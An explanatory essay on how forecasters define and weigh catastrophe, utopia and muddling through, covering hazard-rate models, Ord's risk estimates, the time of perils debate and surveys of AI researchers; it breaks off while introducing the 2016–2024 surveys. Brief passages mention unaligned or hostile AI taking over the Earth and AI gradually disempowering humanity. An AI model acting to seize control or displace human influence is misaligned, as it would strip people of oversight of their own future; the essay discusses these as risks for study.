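# Catastrophe, utopia or muddling through: how forecasters weigh humanity's long-run futures

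## What counts as catastrophe, utopia and muddling through

People who forecast humanity's long-run future usually divide it into three outcomes. In a catastrophe, humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. In a utopia, life becomes far better than it is today. In the muddling-through scenario, societies deal with their problems piecemeal and reach neither extreme. Philosophers, risk analysts, AI researchers and forecasters with strong tournament records have all put probabilities on outcomes like these. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they disagree about the world and partly because they define the terms differently.

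The word "catastrophe" causes the most confusion because it can refer to two kinds of event. An existential catastrophe causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may recover, and a common threshold is the death of a tenth of the world's people. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) illustrated the difference with an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States, which he thought unlikely to end the species, and a pandemic that kills 95% of people but misses a few groups in quarantine. Both would be global catastrophes, but neither would be existential unless the survivors could never rebuild. Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but never recover from.

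### Three ways of dividing the future

Bostrom sorted humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He treated the "human condition" as a range of technological capability, and the families differ in whether civilisation falls below that range, stays within it or rises above it.

Extinction here means that humanity dies out within 100,000 years, a horizon he chose for the sake of being specific, and leaves no meaningful successor. Recurrent collapse means that civilisation falls, recovers and falls again without end. This scenario is demanding because whatever brings civilisation down must be strong enough to defeat every advanced society, including those that see it coming, yet too weak to kill the species. There is no historical example, since every recorded collapse was local and other societies carried on. In a plateau, humanity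 either stays near its present level or develops a good deal further and then levels off permanently.

Bostrom defines a posthuman condition as one with at least one of these features: more than a trillion people, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of the population far cleverer than any human now alive, near-complete control by most people over what they see and feel, psychological suffering becoming rare, or some other change as profound. He conceded that the list is vague and arbitrary. A posthuman future need not be a utopia, since a population of more than a trillion would qualify even if everyone in it were miserable. Of the features listed, only the reduction in suffering is plainly good in itself.

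A decade later, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) proposed four different classes of trajectory in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is now. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, technology puts it on a fundamentally different course, and on an astronomical trajectory it spreads beyond Earth. The team acknowledged that the classes overlap, because a technological breakthrough could lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space. They also counted as "human" any civilisation that traces back to people now living, even one led by engineered species or robots. A forecaster who regards replacement by machines as the end of humanity would classify that future differently.

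The status quo is the hardest of these classes to define. It could mean that the state of the world stays the same or that its trends continue, but continuing trends soon change the state of the world. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be almost 50 times richer in 2100 than when he wrote. Baum and colleagues called it a matter of interpretation whether such growth counts as continuity or transformation. Their working rule was that important features of civilisation should remain broadly recognisable to a present-day observer. The United Nations' population projections for 2100, with a 95% range of roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion people, meet that standard.

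Environmental researchers had arrived at a three-way division much earlier. The Global Scenario Group, an international team that the Stockholm Environment Institute convened in 1995, sorted futures for the coming decades by their values and institutions. In *Branch Points*, Gallopín, Hammond and colleagues named the classes Conventional Worlds, Barbarization and Great Transitions, and held that all three were compatible with current trends. Each has two variants. Conventional Worlds rely on free markets (Market Forces) or on sustainability policy within existing institutions (Policy Reform). Barbarization ends in an authoritarian Fortress World or in Breakdown. A Great Transition leads to small self-sufficient communities (Eco-Communalism) or to a renewed global civilisation (the New Sustainability Paradigm). The group offered these as plausible stories rather than predictions, and in *Great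 Transition*, Raskin, Banuri and colleagues called their favoured outcome "perhaps improbable".

Two members of the group, Raskin and Swart, later complained in *Excluded futures* (2020) that official assessments had kept only the middle class of scenarios. They called this "continuity bias" and said it arose because decision-makers prefer conventional futures and modellers calibrate their projections to trends that unfolded gradually. If they are right, the prominence of muddling through in climate and energy scenarios is weak evidence that it is likely, because the method all but guarantees that prominence. This does not show that the neglected futures are probable, however. Raskin and Swart cite COVID-19 as a historical discontinuity, but someone who expects humanity to muddle through could cite it as a shock that the world absorbed.

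### Where "muddling through" comes from

The political scientist Charles Lindblom brought the phrase "muddling through" into the study of government in *The science of "muddling" through* (1959). He described two ways an official could set policy on inflation. The first is to rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then list every possible policy, including abolishing prices and markets, and choose the one that achieves the most of those values. The second is to take a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, allow for a few complications and ignore most other values for the moment.

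Lindblom named these the root and branch methods. According to *"Muddling Through"?*, a University of Utah summary, users of the root method settle their objectives before they analyse policies, while users of the branch method do both at once. Administrators who use the branch method mostly adjust what already exists, as the University of Texas at Austin's *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* explains, and Lindblom thought this was a good thing. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged that Lindblom's critique of the comprehensive (root) method had "stood the test of time well".

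Lindblom was describing a way of making decisions, whereas muddling through in a forecast is an outcome for civilisation. A government that makes only small adjustments could still gradually reach disaster or utopia. Evidence that piecemeal policy works well is therefore not evidence that civilisation will stay between the two.

The table compares the three schemes with the three scenarios. The matches are approximate because Bostrom sorted futures by technology, Baum and colleagues by the overall course of civilisation, and the Global Scenario Group by social order, whereas "catastrophe" and "utopia" are value judgements.

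| Scheme | Catastrophe | Muddling through | Utopia | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Extinction | Plateau; recurrent collapse | Posthumanity, if it goes well | A permanent plateau and endless collapse also count as existential catastrophes |
| Baum and colleagues | Catastrophe | Status quo | Technological transformation; astronomical expansion | Catastrophe includes disasters from which civilisation recovers; transformation may turn out badly |
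| Global Scenario Group | Barbarization | Conventional Worlds | Great Transitions | Barbarization need not be permanent or cause extinction; a Great Transition rests on values and institutions more than on technology |

### The plateau problem

The plateau is the most awkward entry in the table. Bostrom defined an existential disaster as one that either wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth or brings a "permanent and drastic curtailment" of what it could desirably become. If humanity levelled off for ever at a somewhat richer version of the present, that would be an existential catastrophe by this definition, because the potential for anything much better would be gone. This would be true even if nobody had died early and no society had fallen. Bostrom's later typology explicitly lists plateauing, alongside extinction, as a way of failing to reach "technological maturity", the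 stage at which a civilisation has about as much productive power and control over nature as physics allows.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent plateau, but survey respondents probably don't see a plateau as catastrophic. The largest surveys ask people to divide their probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and someone who pictures a world much like today's continuing indefinitely would most naturally put it near the middle. The choice of definition can greatly change the total probability of catastrophe. If a forecaster gives 5% to extinction and 20% to a permanent plateau, her probability of existential catastrophe is at least 25% under Bostrom's definition but may be only 5% under the everyday one.

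Some writers class a comfortable plateau with extinction because of how much a very good future could contain. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, trace this reasoning through the literature they criticise. A low estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth is 10^16 future people. Bostrom's figure is 10^58 if our descendants spread through space and ran conscious minds on computers. Anyone who measures the value of the future by the number of happy lives in it must then conclude that the earthbound plateau captures about one part in 10^42 of what was possible, and that the difference between a plateau and extinction is negligible by comparison. The difference is enormous for someone who does not add up lives in this way, or who doubts that simulated minds would have lives at all.

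Cremer and Kemp object that a definition with this consequence is not neutral. They attribute it to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism (there is value in moving beyond the human form), total utilitarianism (more happy lives are always better) and strong longtermism (effects on the far future can outweigh present needs). Under this definition, near-term extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress both count as existential catastrophes. An Eco-Communalist world that lasted for ever would be among the Global Scenario Group's best outcomes, but an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

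Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share these values is only suggestive. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the wider family of views to which total utilitarianism belongs. A 2007 survey of members of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90% from men. Those results describe people who join such an association, and Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked. Their claim that equating a plateau with extinction is "likely unintuitive to many" is a reasonable guess about public opinion. They want public deliberation and more surveys.

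Cremer and Kemp think a vaguer definition does not solve the problem. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but leaves "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then decide what its potential is in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that one cannot list the threats to something before saying what it is, and that unstated values are harder to challenge than Bostrom's stated ones. They accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid certain futures, including extinction.

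Cremer and Kemp propose studying the probability of extinction and of mass death separately from the ethics of what makes a future good. This is sound advice for forecasting, because analysts can count deaths, and a threshold in deaths spares forecasters an argument about value. It would also help prevent journalists from reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as a one-in-six chance of extinction, a mistake Cremer and Kemp found repeatedly. But the separation cannot be complete for anyone studying the whole range of outcomes, because utopia can't be defined by a number of deaths. A survey that asks how likely an "extremely good" future is will collect a prediction and a value judgement in the same number.

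### Reading the probabilities

Forecasters can't measure how often humanity goes extinct, because history happens only once. A probability in this field is therefore a degree of belief, or credence. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% probability is about as confident that it will happen as that they would draw the one red ball from an urn of ten. Bostrom argued that credences need not be arbitrary, since there can be grounds for judging one set less reasonable than another even when no one can say what will happen.

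Surveys and tournaments have to summarise many people's credences, and the choice between median and mean matters more here than in most subjects. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is their total divided by the number of people. Imagine three forecasters who divide 100% among catastrophe, muddling through and utopia. One answers 5, 90 and 5; another 5, 15 and 80; the last 80, 15 and 5. The mean for catastrophe is 30% but the median is 5%, because the one alarmed respondent raises only the mean. The three means add up to 100%. The three medians are 5%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 25%, so a reader who sees only medians could wrongly conclude that the group found every future unlikely.

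Many forecasts are also conditional: they give the probability of one thing if another happens. In surveys, for instance, AI researchers say how good or bad they expect the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) to be if it is built. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if such machines are built, and a 50% chance that they exist by 2100. This route to disaster then contributes 5% to her overall figure, and other routes add to it. Quoting the 10% as her overall probability of catastrophe would ignore both her doubt that the machines will be built, which lowers the figure, and other risks such as pandemics, which raise it.

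The time horizon may change the answer more than anything else. Bostrom collected several expert estimates that look comparable but cover different periods and outcomes. He reported that the astronomer Martin Rees put humanity's chance of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50%. The philosopher John Leslie gave a 30% chance that humanity would fail to survive the next five centuries, which is about 7% a century if the risk is spread evenly. Bostrom had written in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he set no time limit and counted more than extinction. He also warned that scholars who find the threat severe are more likely to write books about it, so published estimates may run high.

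As the period lengthens, the chance that humanity has at some point gone extinct can only grow, as can the chance that it has become posthuman, while the chance that it has stayed within the middle band throughout can only shrink. A forecaster can therefore, without contradiction, give muddling through a 90% chance up to 2100 and almost no chance in the long run.

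## Theoretical arguments about whether a middle course can last

The simplest argument that muddling through cannot last rests on one assumption, that the danger never goes away. Let r be the hazard rate: the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century, provided none has happened before. If r is the same in every century, the chance of getting through n centuries is

(1 − r)^n

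In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If every later century were just as dangerous, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%. The chance would drop below half within four centuries and reach about one in 80 million after a hundred. A lower constant risk would slow the fall towards zero but not prevent it. At 1% a century, the chance would take about 69 centuries to fall to half.

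Now suppose that the hazard starts at the same 1/6 but halves each century, to 1/12, then 1/24 and so on. The chance of surviving every century is 5/6 × 11/12 × 23/24 and so on, which levels off at about 70%.

Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk per century falls fast enough that the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. If the risk runs 1/6, 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 and so on, the total is infinite. Humanity then has about a 60% chance of surviving ten centuries, 28% for a thousand and 9% for a million, and the limit is again zero. Two forecasters can therefore give the same risk for the present century and still disagree completely about the long run, because one expects the risk to fall quickly and the other doesn't.

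The formula also leaves out the possibility that humanity ends the middle course by reaching utopia. Suppose that each century brings a one-in-six chance of catastrophe and a one-in-six chance of a utopia that is safe once reached. How long the middle course lasts depends on the sum of these chances, and the probability that humanity is still muddling through after ten centuries is (2/3)^10, or under 2%. The eventual split between catastrophe and utopia depends on their ratio, so it is even in this case and would be two to one for catastrophe if utopia were half as likely as catastrophe in every century.

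### Ord's estimates and his revisions

Ord put the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers at about one in 10,000, a very small part of his total of one in six. Engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that does not share human aims made up roughly four-fifths of the total, and most of the rest came from other human-made dangers, some of them unforeseen.

Ord also guessed that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential. Combined with his one-in-six estimate of the risk this century, this implies that humanity would have about a 60% chance of doing so if it survives the century. That chance would be zero if the risk per century stayed constant, so Ord must expect the risk to fall a long way. His estimates still imply more danger after this century than the halving example, in which the chance is 84%.

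In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk given four years after the book came out, Ord reviewed four of the dangers. He gave no new numbers because, he said, he had rounded the originals, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much.

| Danger | Estimate for the next 100 years | Direction by February 2024 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down | Emissions are well below the worst pathway; very high climate sensitivity looks less likely |
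| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up | Russia's invasion of Ukraine; the last US–Russian arms treaty nearing its end; a collapse in funding for arms-control work |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed | Vaccines within a year, but weak institutions, continued risky research and wider access to biotechnology |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed | More government attention, but a race between the largest technology companies |

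Estimates of climate risk have fallen partly because scientists have learned more. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord pointed out that this is evidence that the risk was always lower than people feared. Of the two changes, only cuts in emissions, which actually lowered the risk, show humanity adapting.

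One of Ord's reassurances about AI is now weaker. He noted that language models are not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, so the scenario he had stressed in his book did not directly apply to them. He expected that people would be able to build agents out of them, and developers have since done so. The Generalist's later interview with him still gives his figure as roughly one in six.

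None of these numbers is very reliable. *The Precipice* warns readers not to treat them as objective or precise, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's explanation that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". Researchers disagree even about that. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) contrasts Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's judgement that full extinction from a biological weapon or engineered agent is extremely unlikely, though not ruled out. The two assessments differ partly because Ord also counts catastrophes that leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh himself thinks robust likelihoods are not possible here.

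### The time of perils

The optimistic story is usually called the "time of perils" hypothesis, a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Sagan imagined that on many worlds a species discovers science and soon acquires the means to destroy itself, and that some of these civilisations learn to limit what they do and survive, while the others perish.

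The philosopher David Thorstad has made the fullest case against relying on the time of perils hypothesis, first in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and then in *High risk, low reward* (2023). His main target is the belief that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, but his model also shows what forecasters must assume if they rely on the hypothesis. He supposes a 20% existential risk in each of N dangerous centuries, followed by a permanently much lower risk. Humanity's chance of reaching safety is 64% if N is 2, but about one in 70,000 if N is 50.

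The later risk also has to be very low. In Thorstad's calculations, an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 extra centuries of human life if the high risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01% a century. If it falls only to 1%, the same action is worth 1.6 centuries. If the high risk lasts 50 centuries, the action is worth a tenth of a century however safe the world later becomes, because humanity would almost certainly never reach the safer period.

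People who think risk is high today usually blame new technology. Future technology will be even more powerful, so their reasoning seems to imply that risk will rise rather than fall steeply. Thorstad considers three replies.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad finds this hope short on detail and tests it by considering particular virtues. Greater unity would lead governments to care about everyone's survival, not just their own citizens'. But China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so a single world government would care about fewer than seven times as many people as either does now. Thorstad allows for up to a twentyfold increase and thinks even that falls orders of magnitude short of what is needed. More patient institutions, such as commissioners for future generations, have helped somewhat with climate policy, but he doubts that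 voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

The second hope is settling other planets, which would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these account for very little of Ord's estimate of total risk. A Martian colony would help less against an engineered disease that travellers could carry, or a hostile AI able to take over the Earth. Civilisations separated by light years might be safe from one another's disasters, but settlement on that scale is many millennia away, and humanity would probably not survive a time of perils that long.

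The third reply comes from economics, and Thorstad counts it among the best. Some economists believe that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that existential risk could follow the same path, because rich societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner modelled consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that most worry people come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, because the tools for deflecting an asteroid away from Earth could be used to send one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumed that societies divide their resources optimally, but global safety is a public good, and each country would rather leave others to pay for it.

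Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model and believe the new version survives Thorstad's criticism. In it, technology A sets the most that people could consume, and policy x, between 0 and 1, sets the share that they do consume. The rest is the price of safety, paid through bans on risky processes or spending on things like pandemic detection. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard is proportional to

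A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

Better technology now raises the hazard directly, which answers Thorstad's first objection. The condition β > α means that restraint lowers the hazard proportionally more than technology raises it, so a society can grow richer and safer at the same time. If α = 1 and β = 2, and technology improves a hundredfold while people cut their consumption to about 3% of what is feasible, they end up roughly three times as rich as before, with a tenth of the hazard.

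The example also shows how much sacrifice the model requires, since those people forgo 97% of what they could have. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a planner would choose a path of this general kind if extra consumption loses its appeal quickly enough as people get richer. They summarise this as "Safety is a luxury". The result holds whatever the planner's discount rate, so it doesn't require unusual foresight, but it depends on there being a planner and on restraint working as well as the formula assumes. Recent experience offers limited support. According to Ord, spending on defences against future pandemics after COVID-19 was disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States, though both countries are rich and had just been reminded of the danger.

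Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a stronger argument against standing still. If the hazard depends on the level of technology and technology stops improving, the hazard never falls to zero and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one would presumably end in disaster. A permanent plateau of the kind Bostrom described would then lead slowly to extinction. In their December 2025 revision of the paper, they concluded that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

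Another reply is that the hazard may not be constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, starts with the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that constant rate, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The critique calls the second figure intuitively much too low. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, are state risks, which persist as long as the world stays in a certain condition. Others are transition risks, which humanity faces once. For example, if people develop superintelligent AI and survive, that risk may be largely over, and if such AI turns out to be impossible, the risk never existed.

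Uncertainty about the rate also matters. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure at least ten times too high. Suppose a forecaster finds annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01% equally believable. The correct way to estimate the chance of surviving 10,000 years is to average the survival chances under the two rates, which gives about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Averaging the rates first gives only about 0.4%. The forecaster's estimate of the annual risk is lower for distant centuries, even if the world becomes no safer, because reaching those centuries would be evidence that the lower rate was right.

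This weakens the argument from a constant hazard but does not show that a time of perils is ending. The critique suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, the author called it a subjective judgement. Such odds may justify spending on prevention, but a forecaster who accepted them would still expect humanity not to survive in the long term.

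Thorstad explicitly leaves open one route to safety, in which advanced AI puts civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. Many defenders of the time of perils hypothesis are counting on this route. But a civilisation controlled in this way would no longer be muddling through, and neither would one spread across many stars. Of the proposed ways out of the time of perils, only growing wealth combined with stricter safety policy looks much like a continuation of the middle course.

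### Could progress itself raise the hazard?

Bostrom explores the opposite possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care.

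His main illustration is a counterfactual about nuclear weapons, which are hard to make because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known this. If a bomb had needed only common materials and a kitchen appliance, cities could not have lasted, because a few people in every large population would have been willing to use one.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of about 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world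 output for more than a decade. Devastation on that scale would be a global catastrophe, but not necessarily an existential one. He claims only that nobody can be confident the hypothesis is false, not that he has proved it.

If Bostrom is right, muddling through is itself a problem, because piecemeal policy relies on trying something and correcting the mistakes, and after a black ball there may be no second attempt. The protections he suggests, effective global government and worldwide policing intrusive enough to stop a single determined person, would depart greatly from present politics.

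The urn leaves out how inventions affect one another. A white ball can make a later black ball harmless or less deadly. Ord describes two candidates. One is sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unknown pathogen before anyone shows symptoms. The other is cleaning indoor air with filters and germicidal ultraviolet light. Both would work against engineered diseases as well as natural ones, require little of the public and help defenders without helping attackers. If enough inventions are like these, progress could lower the hazard. Bostrom's remedy also carries a risk, since a government with such surveillance powers could make a tyranny permanent.

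The timing of protective inventions also matters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology can be sped up but safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. Slow technological growth then leaves a chance of lasting survival, but fast growth reduces that chance to zero. Their general case for faster growth assumes that protection keeps pace, through either the same progress or policy. They also accept that stopping could be safer if the danger lies in making a discovery, as with an experiment that might go wrong when it is run, rather than in living with the discovery afterwards.

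### Survival without utopia

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that humanity may not reach a very good future even if it avoids catastrophe indefinitely. In their view, a civilisation with material abundance, freedom and no war or disease could easily achieve only a small part of the value that was possible, because one serious moral mistake can forfeit most of it. The civilisation might, for instance, mistreat the digital minds it creates, have a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well, or use the resources of other star systems for something of little worth.

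They argue that the value of a future may behave more like a product than a sum. If it depends on ten separate things, and a civilisation achieves 80% of what is possible on each, averaging the scores gives 80% of the available value, but multiplying them gives only about 11%. A society could therefore look excellent to its own members on every count and still miss most of the available value, much as slave-owning societies failed to see their gravest wrong.

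The conclusion depends heavily on how value is measured. Someone who thinks that goodness has an upper limit, and that a large, free and happy civilisation comes close to it, will think the target is easy to hit. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such views have their own difficulties, but forecasts can't settle this ethical dispute. Even a small target is easier to hit if people aim at it, and future generations could do much better than chance if they reflect carefully on what is good, or trade with one another so that people of each moral outlook get most of what they want.

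Most people would probably call the abundant, peaceful world that MacAskill and Moorhouse think falls short "extremely good", and would probably not call a comfortable plateau a catastrophe. Their argument therefore gives little reason to lower a survey respondent's probability of an extremely good future, but it does give a reason not to treat that probability as an estimate of the chance that humanity gets most of what is possible.

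### Catastrophe in small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that, unlike those discussed so far, would have no specific date. It assumes only that AI systems steadily improve and replace people in more and more roles. No system needs to rebel or suddenly become much more capable.

Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, buy and complain, and partly because these institutions need people to run. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can withhold their cooperation. If machines do this work better and more cheaply, institutions will depend less on ordinary people, who will lose much of their leverage. These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape laws and public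 opinion, and a state funded by taxes on machines has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in people permanently losing influence over their own future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

Each step would look like adaptation. A firm that automates stays in business, a ministry that hands decisions to software serves the public faster, and a country that refuses may fall behind its rivals. Humanity's record of absorbing shocks is therefore weak evidence against this danger, because each step would count as another success until people could no longer reverse the process.

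Critics can reply that people would notice. If AI systems do what their users ask, citizens could use them to understand what was happening, organise and defend their interests, and they would still hold votes and property when it began. Pensioners in many countries keep political influence without working. The reply is reasonable if the transition is slow, as those who regard AI as a normal technology expect. It is weaker if whoever holds back first loses out to competitors, because everyone could then see the problem but nobody could stop it alone. The comparison with pensioners is also limited, because they live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves, and no society has yet tested whether legal rights hold when almost nobody's work is needed.

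### A model of the world to 2075

Very few researchers have tried to put such stories into numbers. One attempt is *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio* (2024), from Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative. The paper describes five scenarios, one each for an economic boom and collapse, a climate cataclysm, runaway AI, the escape of synthetic organisms and a world war. It uses 19 indicators, such as output and trade, that cover technology, society, ecology, health, the economy and government. It extends 10 to 50 years of past data to 2075 and adjusts the growth rates to fit the events in each scenario.

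They found that the world recovers from a single catastrophe within about 25 years, but shows no visible recovery by 2075 if several strike close together around mid-century. This appears to support the view that humanity can muddle through anything except several disasters in close succession.

But the modellers assumed both results from the start. They modelled single catastrophes on the Great Depression, whose effects lasted about a decade and were worst in the first five to seven years. The Depression was a financial collapse that left farms, factories and most people intact, and governments acted to end it. In the war scenario, nuclear winter and mass starvation cut output in 2070 to 80% below its 2025 level, yet output just about regains that level by 2075. A starving world's economy would have to grow by nearly 40% a year to do this. In the synthetic biology scenario, output stays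 at or above its normal path despite two disastrous laboratory leaks, partly because the modellers disregarded the long-term ecological damage.

*Quantitative scenarios* changes its assumptions for combined catastrophes. It makes growth negative across the indicators, allows only "minimal rebound till 2075" and, for the scenario in which everything goes wrong, increases the damage by up to 30%. The modelled world's failure to recover therefore follows from these assumptions. The paper is also inconsistent about how many catastrophes it takes to put humanity on a path towards extinction. The abstract gives three to five with a modest interaction between them, the discussion gives five to seven when the damage only doubles, and the conclusion gives two or more.

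The modellers acknowledge many of these limits. They tracked economic decline without modelling deaths, and even their worst scenario does not end in extinction. They describe the exercise as a set of if-then conditions and assign no probability to any of the five catastrophes. All five narratives began as extinction scenarios, so the exercise could not have produced a very good future.

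## Surveys that ask for the whole range of outcomes

Many surveys about humanity's long-run prospects ask only how likely disaster is. Since 2012, however, several surveys of AI researchers have used a question that covers good outcomes as well as bad. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five descriptions of its overall long-run effect on humanity: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad".

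The answers concern only one technology, but they are among the few figures that show how people divide probability across the whole range of futures.

### The 2012–13 survey

Bostrom and a fellow philosopher, Vincent Müller, put the question to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended one on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities like a person's), members of a Greek professional association for AI researchers, and the hundred most cited living authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) answered (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The table gives the mean probability for each option, in per cent.

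| Group | Answered | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| General AI conference | 72 of 111 (65%) | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
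| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

The two bad options add up to 31%, which Müller and Bostrom summarised as about a one-in-three chance that the development turns out badly for humanity. The two good options add up to 52%.

The overall figures depend heavily on who replied. People from the two conferences supplied 115 of the 170 answers, and their combined mean for "extremely bad" was about 22%, compared with about 7% in the other two groups. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the overall mean from 18% to about 12%. That calculation assumes that the people who did not reply would have answered like those who did, which is a strong assumption for the Greek association, where nine in ten did not reply.

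The conference groups also had closer ties to Müller and Bostrom, who ran the survey. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the meetings on general AI, and their invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. They acknowledged that this familiarity affected the response rates.

They described the split in the answers as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. The labels fit poorly, because by their own account most people at the general AI conference did technical work. The two conference groups also disagreed about AI. Those at the philosophy conference were often sceptical of claims that progress would be easy, while those at the general AI conference wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. Both groups may have given "extremely bad" more weight because they had thought longer about the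 consequences of such machines, or because people with that worry are more likely to attend such conferences, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The general AI group stands out for giving 52% to the best and worst outcomes together and only 12% to "neutral". The most cited authors gave the extremes 28% and put by far the most weight on "on balance good". People who worked towards general AI evidently expected it to have a larger effect, whether good or bad.

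Respondents may also have been thinking of something more powerful than HLMI. Müller and Bostrom had defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. But just before the question about good and bad outcomes, they had asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once HLMI existed. The median estimate was a 75% chance within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom also present the answers on outcomes under the heading of superintelligence, although the question mentions only HLMI.

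### The surveys from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run a larger series of surveys with collaborators. It contacts researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences and, since 2023, in one leading journal. Its definition of HLMI is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires machines to beat human workers at every task. It also changed the two extreme options, adding "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of "extremely good" and replacing "existential catastrophe" with "human extinction" as the example of "extremely bad".

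*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the one from 2016. It also summarises a separate 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and co-authors, who asked the same five-option question. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reported that survey's answers to a narrower question, which asks for the probability that future advances in AI cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio gave no results for the five options.

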